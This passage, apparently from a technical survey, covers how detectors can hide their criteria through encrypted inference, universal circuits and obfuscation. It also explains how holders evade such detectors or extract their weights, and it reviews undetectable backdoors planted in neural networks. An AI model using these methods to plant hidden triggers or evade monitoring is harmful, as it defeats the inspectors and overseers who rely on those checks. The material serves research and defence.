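The server never sees the DNA, but the user sees the network's real intermediate values instead of random shares. Galanopoulos and colleagues therefore write, "Model confidentiality is not claimed." A user who knows the inputs and outputs of one part of the network can work out that part's weights separately, which is far easier than reconstructing the whole network from its final answers. For a linear layer with 768 inputs and no biases, 768 suitable input-output pairs would be enough, and a single text of 103 tokens could supply 103 of them.

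This did no harm in the experiment, because DNAGPT's weights are public and were only a substitute for a private service's weights. The same design would be useless for a detector with a secret criterion, even though it keeps the weights on the owner's server and encrypts everything the server receives.

### What the layers reveal

Even a protocol that hides every weight usually reveals the network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. *OptiPrime* (2026), another two-party system, treats the architecture as public, as is standard. Both sides need the architecture to know which operation comes next and how many numbers to exchange.

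*SECO* (2024) explains that purely homomorphic protocols can hide the network's structure, because the user only sends encrypted data and receives an encrypted answer. This works only when the owner runs the network, so it doesn't help with encrypted-weight inference.

The structure can reveal much about what a detector examines. An input of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers is almost certainly a colour picture, and a table with tens of thousands of word vectors means the detector reads text. One output suggests a yes-or-no decision, and ten suggest ten classes. The layer sizes may also match a well-known public network. For example, a network with 32 layers, internal vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is probably based on Llama-3-8B.

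Knowing the base network helps someone evade the detector. If the owner changed only the last few layers, the user can download the public weights of all the others and use them to evade the detector, as they could if only the last layer were encrypted. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) deliberately splits a language model this way to save time. The user runs the public layers on their own machine, and the slow two-party protocol covers only the private layers at the end.

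The network's structure doesn't reveal which face, word or subject the detector looks for. Two detectors built from the same base network, one for extremist messages and one for cooking recipes, can have identical layers. Even the type of data may be unclear from the structure of the inner layers alone. DNAGPT, which processes DNA sequences, has 12 blocks, internal vectors of 768 numbers and 12 attention heads per block, the same as BERT-base, which processes ordinary text.

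An owner can therefore hide quite a lot by using a common architecture. If hundreds of different detectors use the same public network with a single output, the user learns very little from its structure. Revealing the structure matters more when the owner designed it for the task, or when the design itself is a trade secret.

### Padding the network

The simplest way to hide a network's size is for the owner to add dummy neurons with weights of 0 and dummy layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. Because the weights are hidden, the user can't tell a dummy neuron from a real one, or tell apart networks padded to the same shape.

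Sadeghi and Schneider used a small classifier of sonar echoes, with 60 inputs, 12 neurons and 2 outputs, to measure how much computation it takes to hide a network's structure. An earlier proposal was to embed this network in a grid of five layers with 15 neurons each. Each neuron takes up to 1,330 logic gates, so padding the network from 12 neurons to 75 increases the total from about 16,000 gates to nearly 100,000.

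The user still learns that the network has at most five layers, with at most 15 neurons per layer. To hide whether a network is very small or very large, the small one would have to use as many computing resources as the large one every time.

### Circuits that can imitate any other circuit

A universal circuit hides the structure in a different way. It is a fixed, public circuit that can imitate every circuit up to a certain size, depending on its settings. If p is the list of settings that makes the universal circuit UC imitate the function f, then for every input x,

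UC(p, x) = f(x).

The owner and the user run an ordinary two-party protocol on the universal circuit, with the settings as the owner's secret input and the data as the user's. The user knows every gate and wire of the universal circuit but not which function the settings make it compute. This is called private function evaluation because it hides the function as well as the numbers in it.

Garbled circuits already do part of this, since the user in the threshold example couldn't tell an AND gate from an OR gate. But the user can see which gate's output goes into which other gate. To hide these connections, a universal circuit contains many switches. Each switch has two inputs, a and b, and a secret setting, c. It computes

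d = c AND (a XOR b)

and outputs a XOR d and b XOR d. If c is 0, then d is 0 and the two values come out as they went in. If c is 1, they come out swapped. With enough switches, the owner can send any value to any gate that needs it. Each switch adds only one AND gate to the cost, since XOR gates are almost free in modern garbled circuits.

In 1976, Leslie Valiant showed how to build a universal circuit for circuits of size n, counting inputs and gates, with about 5n log₂ n AND gates, or 4.75n log₂ n in a more complicated version. Liu, Yu and colleagues reduced this to about 3n log₂ n in *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits*. No design can avoid growth proportional to n log₂ n. Each gate can take its inputs from any of roughly n places, and specifying one takes about log₂ n bits, so the settings alone need about n log₂ n bits.

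For a circuit of size 1,024, the formula gives 3 × 1,024 × 10 = 30,720 AND gates, or 30 times the original size. Liu and colleagues also built universal circuits for some real tasks, which came out slightly smaller than the formula predicts:

| Task | Size of the original circuit | AND gates in the universal circuit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit check | 82 | 1,160 | 14 times |
| AES encryption | 38,518 | 1.58 million | 41 times |
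| SHA-256 hash | 201,206 | 9.65 million | 48 times |

Neural networks offer a shortcut, because they consist of many copies of the same unit. Sadeghi and Schneider built universal circuits that rearrange the connections between whole neurons and leave the gates inside each neuron in place. For the sonar classifier, this added only 2,304 gates. Applying Valiant's construction directly would have added 4.2 million. They compared two versions of their method with padding, running all three on one laptop:

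| Method | What the user can still learn about the size | Gates | Data exchanged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding to a 5 × 15 grid | at most 5 layers of 15 neurons | 99,750 | 4.2 MB | 11.3 seconds |
| Universal circuit for 12 neurons | at most 12 neurons | 18,264 | 0.79 MB | 4.0 seconds |
| Universal circuit for 75 neurons | at most 75 neurons | 127,121 | 5.4 MB | 13.4 seconds |

The universal circuit for 12 neurons used fewer resources than padding and better hid how the neurons were connected. All three methods still reveal the number of inputs and outputs, the precision of the numbers, and the maximum number of connections allowed per neuron.

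Nobody seems to have run a modern image or language network inside a universal circuit. The sonar classifier is tiny by comparison, and the computation required grows quickly with network size. One pass through a large image classifier takes billions of multiplications, each of which needs many gates. If the whole calculation took a trillion gates, a general universal circuit would be about 120 times larger. Rearranging whole neurons would take less computation, but even the ordinary two-party protocols, which leave the structure visible, are slow for networks of this size.

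Zero-knowledge proofs, a related technique, have hidden the structure of a larger network. In such a proof, the owner convinces somebody that it ran a particular secret network correctly, without revealing the network. Earlier proofs for image networks hid the weights but revealed the complete architecture. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, hid both for VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, and producing the proofs took only 30% longer than with the best earlier method. However, the owner runs the network itself on an input that everybody can read, so the method doesn't keep a user's data private.

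## Can a device see the detector's answer without learning what it looks for?

Only the owner can read the answers from hidden keyword searches and encrypted networks, and two-party inference needs a connection to the owner's server. None of these suits a device that has to block a file or refuse an input by itself, possibly while offline. Program obfuscation is meant to hide the criterion in code that such a device can run alone and whose answer it can read.

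### The ideal, and a program that cannot meet it

An obfuscator is a compiler that takes a program P and returns a scrambled program O(P). The scrambled program must compute the same function and may be only moderately longer and slower. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, define the ideal as a "virtual black box": whatever a holder can feasibly compute from the code, someone with only oracle access could compute too. In symbols, for every feasible program A that reads the code and outputs 0 or 1, there must be a feasible program S that can only submit inputs to P and see the answers, such that

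|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S(answers from P) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligible. A's output can be a guess about any yes-or-no fact, such as whether a keyword begins with "f".

The same researchers proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their proof uses two small programs that share two secret random numbers, say 4821 and 7306. The first program, a lock, outputs 7306 if its input is 4821 and 0 otherwise. The second, a tester, takes another program as input and runs it on 4821. The tester outputs 1 if the result is 7306 and 0 otherwise.

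Someone with only oracle access would have to guess 4821 by luck to get anything but 0 from the lock. Getting a 1 from the tester takes just as much luck, because they would have to write a program that happens to turn 4821 into 7306. If the secret numbers are 128 bits long, neither will happen in practice, so this person can't tell the lock from a program that always outputs 0.

Someone who has the code can give the lock to the tester as input, and the tester outputs 1. If a program that always outputs 0 replaced the lock, the tester would output 0. Having the code therefore lets someone tell the two cases apart, which oracle access could not. Scrambling doesn't help, because the scrambled lock must still turn 4821 into 7306 and the scrambled tester must still run whatever it receives. The attack also works if the lock and tester form a single program, with an extra input bit that selects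 between them, because the holder can run one half on the other.

A logic circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so an obfuscated lock might be too long to fit into the tester. Barak and colleagues solve this with extra cryptography, and their final result is stronger than the simple version. They show that there are programs whose original source anyone can recover from any working copy of the code, although oracle access doesn't reveal even one particular bit about them. This remains true if the obfuscator has unlimited time, or if the obfuscated code may occasionally give a wrong answer. Under common assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, it also holds for circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Such circuits are closely related to small neural networks.

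Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their programs are contrived. Few detectors have reason to run their own code on a secret input. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but one could still exist for a particular kind of detector.

### Functions that the answers give away

For many detectors, oracle access alone can reveal the criterion. Suppose a detector uses the six-word dictionary from the keyword search and fires on "cargo" or "ferry". The holder submits each word as a one-word document and has the whole criterion after six answers. A dictionary of 100,000 words takes 100,000 answers, which is still little work for a computer.

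Barak and colleagues point out that functions learnable from queries are trivial to obfuscate. The owner can run the learning algorithm on the detector and publish the resulting program. This satisfies the definition, because the program's holder could have produced the same code from the detector's answers, but it hides nothing. A "virtual black box" guarantee therefore protects a detector only to the extent that it is hard to learn from queries. How well this kind of model extraction works on real networks is a separate, practical question.

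### An exact secret and the cost of guessing

A detector can keep its criterion secret if its answers almost never give the holder any information. The simplest case is a detector that looks for one exact string. The owner mixes a random number, called a salt, into the string and hashes the result with a public scrambling function that nobody knows how to reverse. The owner then stores the hash and the salt together. The detector mixes the same salt into each string it examines, hashes it, and fires if the result matches the stored hash, which is how websites check passwords.

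The salt makes the same secret produce different hashes in different detectors. A holder can't look the hash up in a table prepared in advance, or notice that two detectors look for the same thing. But the salt does nothing to stop the holder from guessing. At a billion guesses per second, trying every possibility takes:

| Secret | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| A word from a dictionary of 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
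| A ten-digit telephone number | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| A random 40-bit number | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| A random 80-bit number | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

On average the holder succeeds in half that time. The owner can use a deliberately slow hash function, but this also slows the detector. If each guess took a millisecond, trying every 40-bit number would take 35 years on one processor and 13 days on a thousand. Even a 100-character sentence is a poor secret if it appears on a public website, because the holder can hash every sentence on the web.

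The spyware Gauss, which the security company Kaspersky Lab described in 2012, shows how long such a secret can last in practice. One part of Gauss was encrypted, and the program computed the key from details of the machine it ran on, such as the names of installed software. If those details didn't match the intended target's, the key was wrong and that part stayed unreadable. Kaspersky's analysts tried millions of combinations without success and asked the public for help. A decade later, nobody had published a solution. These failures don't prove that the method is secure, because anyone who tried the right combination of names could decrypt that part immediately.

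### Programs that almost never fire

Cryptographers call a family of programs evasive if, for any input x picked in advance, a randomly chosen program C from the family almost never fires on it:

Pr[C(x) = 1] ≤ ε,

where ε is again negligible. Detectors for a random 128-bit number are evasive, since any particular input has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being the right one. The definition depends on what the holder knows. If only ten programs were plausible, the family would not be evasive.

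*Obfuscation for Evasive Functions* (Barak, Bitansky and colleagues, 2014) motivates the idea with a practical example, software patches. When a company discovers that certain rare inputs make its software misbehave, it releases a patch that recognises and blocks them. Attackers can study the patch to learn the inputs, then use them against the many computers that won't install it for months. An obfuscated patch would block the inputs without revealing them.

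Oracle access to an evasive program is almost useless because, as the University of Toronto's *Lecture 9* notes, answering 0 every time would imitate the oracle almost perfectly. A virtual black box for such a program therefore gives its holder no more information than a program that always answers 0.

Barak, Bitansky and colleagues distinguish hiding the inputs that make a program fire from hiding facts about the program. An obfuscator could hide every firing input and still reveal one bit of the original code. Another could hide every yes-or-no fact about the code and still let someone holding the program find a firing input, because one such input among a great many may not determine any particular fact. If each program fires on only a limited number of inputs, hiding the facts also hides the inputs. A patch mainly has to hide its firing inputs, but an owner whose choice of target is sensitive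 also has to hide facts about that target.

Barak, Bitansky and colleagues constructed a family of evasive programs, taking inputs of any length, for which no obfuscator can conceal which inputs make the program fire. They showed how to hide only programs that test whether a hidden polynomial equals zero, and those results relied on newer and less tested assumptions than LWE.

### Compute first, then compare

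Two teams found a much larger class in 2017. Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, obfuscate programs that apply any feasible function f to their input and compare the result with a target y:

CC[f, y](x) = 1 if f(x) = y, and 0 otherwise.

Goyal, Koppula and Waters independently found essentially the same construction, which they called lockable obfuscation. It was the first way to obfuscate complex programs under a standard assumption. Both f and y stay hidden as long as y is hard to predict even for someone who knows f.

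With such a program, a detector could check whether 100 particular bits of a file have 100 particular values. The function f picks out the bits, y is the list of values, and the holder learns neither. A variant releases a message only when f(x) = y. The encrypted part of Gauss worked in a broadly similar way but had no security proof.

The construction encodes f as a chain of steps. At each step, the holder picks one of two encodings, depending on a bit of the input. The holder then multiplies the picked encodings together. For each output bit of f, this produces a value of the form s × a + error, as in LWE encryption. The hidden number s depends on the input, and the hidden number a depends on whether that output bit is 0 or 1. The owner chooses the a's at random, except that those matching the bits of y must add up to 0.

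This toy version works modulo 64 and uses single numbers in place of the real scheme's large matrices. The target y is 101.

| Output position | a if the bit is 0 | a if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 33 | 20 |
| Second | 51 | 8 |
| Third | 14 | 57 |

The numbers for 1, 0 and 1 are 20, 51 and 57, which add up to 128, or 0 modulo 64. Suppose f outputs 101 for an input with s = 5. Multiplying each number by 5 gives 36, 63 and 29 modulo 64, and small errors change these to 37, 62 and 30. They add up to 129, or 1 modulo 64. The detector fires because this is only the sum of the errors.

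Another input makes f output 100 and has s = 7. With errors, the holder gets 13, 38 and 33, which add up to 84, or 20 modulo 64. The errors alone couldn't produce a result that far from 0, so the detector doesn't fire. The holder sees these sums but never s or the table. In the toy version, a wrong output could land near 0 by chance, but large matrices make that vanishingly unlikely.

Wichs and Zirdelis show that their method of exact comparison can also handle data that varies slightly. It does this with a secure sketch, which is helper data that lets anyone with a string close to y recover y itself. The obfuscated program contains the sketch, uses it to correct its input, and compares the result with y. Obfuscation stops the sketch from leaking partial information.

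However, accepting near matches weakens secrecy. Suppose y is a random 256-bit fingerprint and the detector accepts any string that differs from y in at most 32 bits. About 2¹³⁶ strings are that close, so a random guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁰ chance of succeeding instead of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. That would still be secure enough, but fingerprints of real pictures are far from random.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee doesn't cover people who know enough about y to make the detector fire. Wichs and Zirdelis explain that it protects y only from people who can't predict y, and that those people will only ever see the answer 0. The program does something useful only for people who know more. Suppose a company puts a detector for a secret report on its employees' computers. An employee without the report learns nothing from the code, but one who plans to leak the report can run the detector on it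 and change the text until the detector stops firing. This matters little for the software patch, because its holders mostly don't know which inputs are dangerous, but it matters a great deal when the people trying to evade the detector already have the item it looks for.

### Why faces and topics fit badly

A detector for a face or a topic has to fire on many inputs that its owner has never seen. Two photographs of one person produce similar but almost never identical lists of features, so the test f(x) = y would fail without a generous tolerance. Inputs that make the detector fire are also easy to find, as with the dog detector in the first section.

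The false alarm rate limits how well such a detector can hide its target. Suppose a face detector looks for one person and wrongly fires on one stranger in a million. A holder who tries photographs of strangers will get a match after about a million attempts, which takes 17 minutes at a thousand photographs per second. This makes the detector no harder to guess than a 20-bit secret. To match an 80-bit secret, it would have to wrongly fire on only one stranger in 10²⁴, a rate too low to measure. The holder can also start with likely targets. If the owner is probably looking for one of 10,000 public figures, trying them all takes ten seconds.

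In 2018, IBM researchers demonstrated DeepLocker, experimental malware designed to hide which face it detected. It sat inside a video-conferencing program and released its harmful part only when a neural network recognised a particular person. The harmful part was encrypted, and the key came from the network's output, so the code contained no readable name, picture or key. The researchers argued that this would make it extremely hard for analysts to discover either the target or the harmful part.

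The demonstration showed that the mechanism worked, but it included no proof that the target was hidden. Investigators with photographs of likely victims could run the network on each one and try the resulting key. A long key doesn't help much against this if only a few thousand people are plausible targets. The network's readable weights might also give investigators clues, as Maciazek and Allison's reconstructions of faces from classifier weights suggest.

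### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) gives a weaker guarantee than a virtual black box, but the guarantee applies to every program. If two circuits have the same size and give the same answer on every input, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, "fire if x is at least 3" and "fire if x is more than 2" are the same detector for whole numbers, and iO hides which version the owner wrote. The guarantee doesn't cover "at least 3" and "at least 2", since these disagree when x is 2. In the guessing game for hidden detectors, the holder can name any two criteria, including two that disagree on some inputs, so iO alone doesn't guarantee that the owner wins.

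iO hides a program as well as any other method can, provided the other method's output isn't too long. A compute-and-compare detector would therefore keep its protection under iO. For most other programs, Barak, Bitansky and colleagues observe, nobody knows how much iO hides. Even the programs in the impossibility proof satisfy iO's definition, although anyone can recover their source from any working copy.

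For years it was unclear whether iO existed. Each proposed construction relied on an assumption invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) built iO from four problems that researchers had studied for other reasons. The first is LWE. The second, learning parity with noise, resembles LWE but has a few large errors instead of many small ones. The third concerns functions that stretch a short random string into a longer random-looking one, with each output bit depending on only a few input bits. The fourth is a version of the Diffie-Hellman problem, a long-standing basis for public-key encryption. All four must be hard even for attackers with considerably more time than cryptographers usually allow.

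Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended this to neural networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They proved that if iO exists for logic circuits, it also exists for neural networks, because a network can be converted to a circuit, obfuscated, and converted back. In principle, an owner could hand over an obfuscated network that runs on its own and gives readable answers, though the holder could still run it on any input and see the answer.

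The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. In the summary of *Diamond iO* (2025), revised in June 2026, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park write that iO "remains far from practical". Many constructions convert functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data, into iO by repeating a slow encryption step for every input bit. Diamond iO does the conversion with matrix products instead, which the researchers estimate is at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster.

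The functional encryption itself is still extremely slow. By their estimate, the improved conversion takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total time needed to run an obfuscated program. Even if the conversion took a billionth of a second, the whole run would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, or about 30 million billion years. The scheme also depends on two assumptions beyond ordinary LWE, one of which is new.

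Some of the same people work on Machina iO, a project to build usable iO at the Ethereum Foundation. The project's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, scheduled its first obfuscation of a program with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026, and calls this the first step beyond "lookup-table scale". The owner of a program with only 20 input bits could publish all million or so answers, which would hide the program's workings perfectly. Even 64 bits is far short of the 1.2 million bits in a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels.

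Some of the overhead is unavoidable. Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2024) proved, under a very mild assumption, that iO must add on the order of s / log s gates to some circuits with s gates. But this addition is small and accounts for almost none of the present overhead.

### Triggers hidden in ordinary weights

Theorists have also studied whether a network can conceal a criterion in weights that anyone can read, without running more slowly. Their work concerns backdoors, which are hidden responses to a secret trigger, like those in the language models that Khilar studied. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a network for judging loan applications. The consultancy that trained it could sell applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval, and the bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the network's accuracy.

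In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved two kinds of result about hiding a backdoor in a neural network. One uses digital signatures and applies to any network, but only to inspectors who can query the network but not see its weights. Such an inspector can't feasibly find a single input on which the altered network and the original disagree. However, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone who reads the weights can easily find the part that checks the signatures.

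The other result covers inspectors who can read every weight, but only for special networks. One such network has a single hidden layer with random weights. Telling an altered version from a clean one is as hard as sparse PCA, the statistical problem of deciding whether a large set of random-looking data varies slightly more along one secret direction. If nobody can tell the networks apart, nobody can recover the trigger from the weights, because trying it would show which network was altered.

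Kalavasis and colleagues proved a similar result for networks trained by any method, if the maker then obfuscates them with iO. Even knowing some triggered inputs doesn't help an inspector create new ones. But the method has iO's present drawbacks, and an inspector would see that the network had been obfuscated.

Two papers from May 2026 try to apply the theory to the image networks that people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove that finding their backdoor is at least as hard as sparse PCA. In nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detection methods did little better than chance. However, the proof compares the altered network with a copy of the trained network to which the researchers added random noise, not with the trained network itself.

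Eggen and colleagues criticise this choice because training would never produce such noisy weights. An inspector who knows what trained weights normally look like might notice the noise, and the proof doesn't establish whether that would lead to the backdoor. Their own method uses directions the network has already learned, and they say its undetectability is a conjecture. They also note that even the 2022 theorem for random networks gives a weaker guarantee than cryptographers normally demand, because an inspector's advantage shrinks as the network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

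None of these theorems shows that trained weights can conceal the fact that a network is looking for a particular face or subject. The network has to recognise that face or subject in inputs its maker didn't design, whereas the trigger in the 2022 proofs is an artificial pattern that the maker picked at random, much like a key.

A holder may also be able to disable a trigger without finding it. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their result that defenders should work harder on neutralising backdoors they can't detect. They cite recent theoretical work on doing so, but in their experiments, retraining the network on clean data weakened the backdoor only in some cases. Eggen and colleagues tried removing little-used weights, limiting the size of weights and adding noise to them, and found that none of these stopped their backdoor without ruining the network.

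## What can the holder learn by running the detector and watching what follows?

The holder can learn a hidden detector's criterion without breaking its encryption. The security proofs cover the code and the encrypted answers, but the holder can also see which data the detector reads and what happens to people after it runs.

### What all the possible detectors have in common

The proofs show only that the holder can't tell which program from a certain class it has. The holder can still see anything that all the programs in the class have in common, such as which files they read, how much data they send and how often they run.

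Suppose the detector's owner is looking for one document on a company's computer. If the detector opens only a folder called "Merger", which contains eight files, the holder learns that the search concerns the merger and has only eight candidates left. If the detector instead reads all 250,000 files on the computer, the holder learns almost nothing, even though the encryption is no stronger.

Bethencourt and colleagues give the example of spyware that checks a computer for security weaknesses known only to its author. If it reads every program, settings file and network message on the machine, investigators learn essentially nothing about which weaknesses it was checking for. If the spyware were an ordinary program, they could identify those weaknesses and patch them.

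Reading everything in a 100-gigabyte collection once would take more than an hour at the speed Dams and colleagues measured for a private search on a laptop. Updates are also a risk, because if a new version starts reading calendar entries, the holder learns that the owner expects to find something there.

A hidden program may also do things the holder can see, as long as every other program in the class would do the same. A detector that deletes matching files breaks this rule, because a detector with another criterion would delete different files.

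### When a consequence gives the answer away

Suppose a messaging company runs an encrypted detector on its users' phones, decrypts the results and closes every account the detector flags. A user can send a message and see whether the account closes. If it does, the detector flagged the message. If the company always acts within a day, an account that is still open the next day means the detector didn't flag it. The user therefore has oracle access to the detector without decrypting anything, but loses an account each time it flags a message.

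A holder who never sees what the owner does with the results learns nothing about what the detector is looking for by running it. The holder produces every ciphertext from code it already has, and the security proof covers anything it can feasibly compute from that code. Seeing an account closed is different because the owner used the secret key to decide whether to close it. The guessing game doesn't include the owner's decisions, so the proof doesn't cover what they reveal.

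The sender therefore learns from a flag only if they find out about its consequences. In the scenario of Bowditch and colleagues, a flagged message leads to a warrant. If the sender never hears of the warrant, they learn nothing about the classifier. An arrest would reveal that the message was flagged, but few people would risk arrest to test a classifier.

### Recovering a linear detector

Suppose the neuron from the earlier sections, with weights 2, −1 and 3 and bias −4, fires when its score is above 0. If the holder sees exact scores, one query reveals the bias and each weight takes one more query, so recovering a detector with 1,000 features takes 1,001 queries.

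If the detector returns only a yes or no, the holder can look for the point where the answer changes. Using the third feature alone, the detector doesn't fire at 0 but does at 4. The holder tries 2 (yes), 1 (no), 1.5 (yes) and 1.25 (no), narrowing in on 4/3. At that point the feature's contribution cancels the bias, so its weight is 3/4 the size of the bias. The same search for the first feature ends at 2, so its weight is half the size of the bias. The second feature has a negative weight, so the holder has to search below 0 and finds the change at −4. If negative values are impossible, the holder can start from an input that fires and raise the second feature until the detector stops firing.

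The holder ends up with the weights 1/2, −1/4 and 3/4 and the bias −1, which are the true numbers divided by 4. This doesn't matter, because dividing all of them by the same positive number never changes the detector's yes-or-no answer.

Each query halves the remaining range, so 20 queries find the crossing point to about one part in a million. Repeating this for 1,000 features takes about 20,000 queries. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) lists an earlier attack on such models that used 20 to 50 queries per weight. If half the answers are yes and each yes closes an account, the search uses up about 10,000 accounts.

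Word counts are whole numbers, which makes the search coarser. If a word triggers the detector when it occurs twice but not once, the holder learns only that its weight is more than half the size of the bias and at most its full size. The holder can still tell which words matter.

This kind of attack is older than most methods for hiding networks. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lowd and Meek published algorithms for reverse-engineering linear classifiers in 2005 and applied them to spam filters.

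### Recovering a deeper network

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares stealing a network's weights through its answers to finding a cipher's key by choosing the messages it encrypts. Cipher designers spent decades learning to prevent such attacks, but people design neural networks mainly for accuracy. Protocols for private inference don't prevent these attacks, because they hide everything except what the holder can learn from the results.

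The attack works because the output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off. Suppose a network's output is ReLU(2x − y − 4). At x = 2 and y = 0, the neuron is just about to switch on. Raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, while lowering x by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. Dividing the difference of 0.2 by the step of 0.1 gives 2, the size of x's weight. The same test on y gives a difference of 0.1, so its weight has size 1. Moving x and y together also gives a difference of 0.1. The difference would be 0.3 if their weights had the same sign, so the signs are opposite.

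In a larger network, other neurons stay active on both sides of the switching point, so the attacker has to do further work to find out which side this neuron is active on. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate its output and attack the second layer in the same way.

Carlini and colleagues recovered a network of about 100,000 weights that reads handwritten digits, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computation. However, the time their method needed to decide which side of each neuron's boundary switches it on grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a much faster method in 2024 and reported recovering eight layers of 256 neurons, but they assumed that the attacker already knew everything else about each neuron's weights. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues explain that, in practice, errors in recovering those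 weights had stopped attacks at about the third layer. They corrected these errors and ran the first complete attack in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

All these attacks need the network's exact numerical output. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) notes that several researchers had therefore described revealing only the label, such as "dog" or "car", as a defence. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) got around this by following the boundary between two labels. The boundary bends only where a neuron switches on or off, so the bends give the attacker the switching points that the exact outputs would have revealed.

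However, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that in that attack's tests on trained networks, the step for finding each neuron's active side used the network's internal values, which an outsider can't see. They replaced that step with a calculation on data the attacker has already collected, and then recovered trained networks from labels alone.

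Hiding a small network's structure in a universal circuit may not help either, because the holder may be able to recover it from the answers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess that a layer has one neuron, then two, then three, and run part of the attack each time. A pattern in the results shows when the guess is right. For image networks, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, work out the size and spacing of the filters from which pixels affect each neuron. With exact outputs, the attack on one small network took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes.

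| Study | Answers used | Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | exact outputs | one of 128 neurons | all weights, 3 million queries |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) | exact outputs | eight of 8 | almost all weights |
| Shen and colleagues (2026) | exact outputs | two of 64 | weights and structure |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) | labels | three of 256, one of 64 | 935,370 weights, with internal values used in one step |
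| Ito and colleagues (2026) | labels | four of 16 | all neurons that matter, 5.3 billion queries |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | labels | six of 16 | all neurons that matter, 106 billion queries |

The smaller network that Ito and colleagues recovered has about 13,500 weights, so the attack took almost 400,000 queries per weight. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of test inputs, though these inputs were random noise, not real pictures. The same three researchers described a further problem with deep networks in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). Some neurons in deep layers are almost always on, and the number of queries needed to find an input that turns one off can grow exponentially with depth. An attacker can often work out the effect of such a neuron from the next layer instead. Even so, nobody has recovered the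 exact weights of a modern image detector from yes-or-no answers alone.

A holder may not need the detector's exact weights. It can collect the detector's answers on many inputs and train its own network to reproduce them. Chen and Fan list attacks of this kind that used fewer queries than the target network had weights. The copy is only approximate, but the holder can read its weights and so use its gradients to find out what the copy responds to.

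### Users who tamper with a joint calculation

In two-party inference, a dishonest user can learn far more from each answer. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed this for protocols that split the network's internal values into shares and assume both sides follow the rules.

Suppose a neuron's score is −2, which is 14 modulo 16, split into a share of 9 for the user and 5 for the owner. ReLU would turn this score into 0. But if the user adds 5 to their share, the score becomes 3, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The user then subtracts 5 from their share of the result, and −2 passes to the next layer as if ReLU weren't there. The owner doesn't notice, because any share looks random.

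By doing this at every layer, the user turns the network into a chain of weighted sums and can then find the weights by solving linear equations. The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that only submits inputs and reads the answers. It recovers the weights exactly, and the number of queries depends on how many weights the network has, not on its depth.

Chen and Fan's attack needs only the network's labels, not the exact outputs that Lehmkuhl and colleagues assumed the user sees. The user finds an input on the boundary between two labels, where even a small change to the network's internal values can change the label. If a neuron's score is −2, adding 1 to it has no effect, since ReLU still outputs 0. The label starts to change when the user adds more than 2, and that threshold reveals the score. On ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights,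 the attack took fewer than 50 queries per weight, or roughly half a billion for the whole network.

Both attacks need the user to see the final answer. If only the owner receives it, tampering helps the user only when a visible consequence follows.

The owner can detect tampering by attaching a secret check value to each of the user's shares. In Lehmkuhl and colleagues' protocol for this, the stage after the user's data arrives takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as in a comparable protocol without the checks, and the preparation adds much more. According to *SIMC 2.0* (2022), the protocol needs at least 15 times as much computation and communication overall as Delphi, the system it builds on. *SIMC*, by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, and the later *SIMC 2.0* reduced this overhead.

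### Getting the owner to decrypt the weights

*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes an even simpler attack on three-party systems. A company encrypts its network's weights and a client encrypts their data, each with their own key. Both send the ciphertexts to an outside server, which computes an encrypted answer. Decrypting the answer requires both keys, so the company partially decrypts it first and the client finishes.

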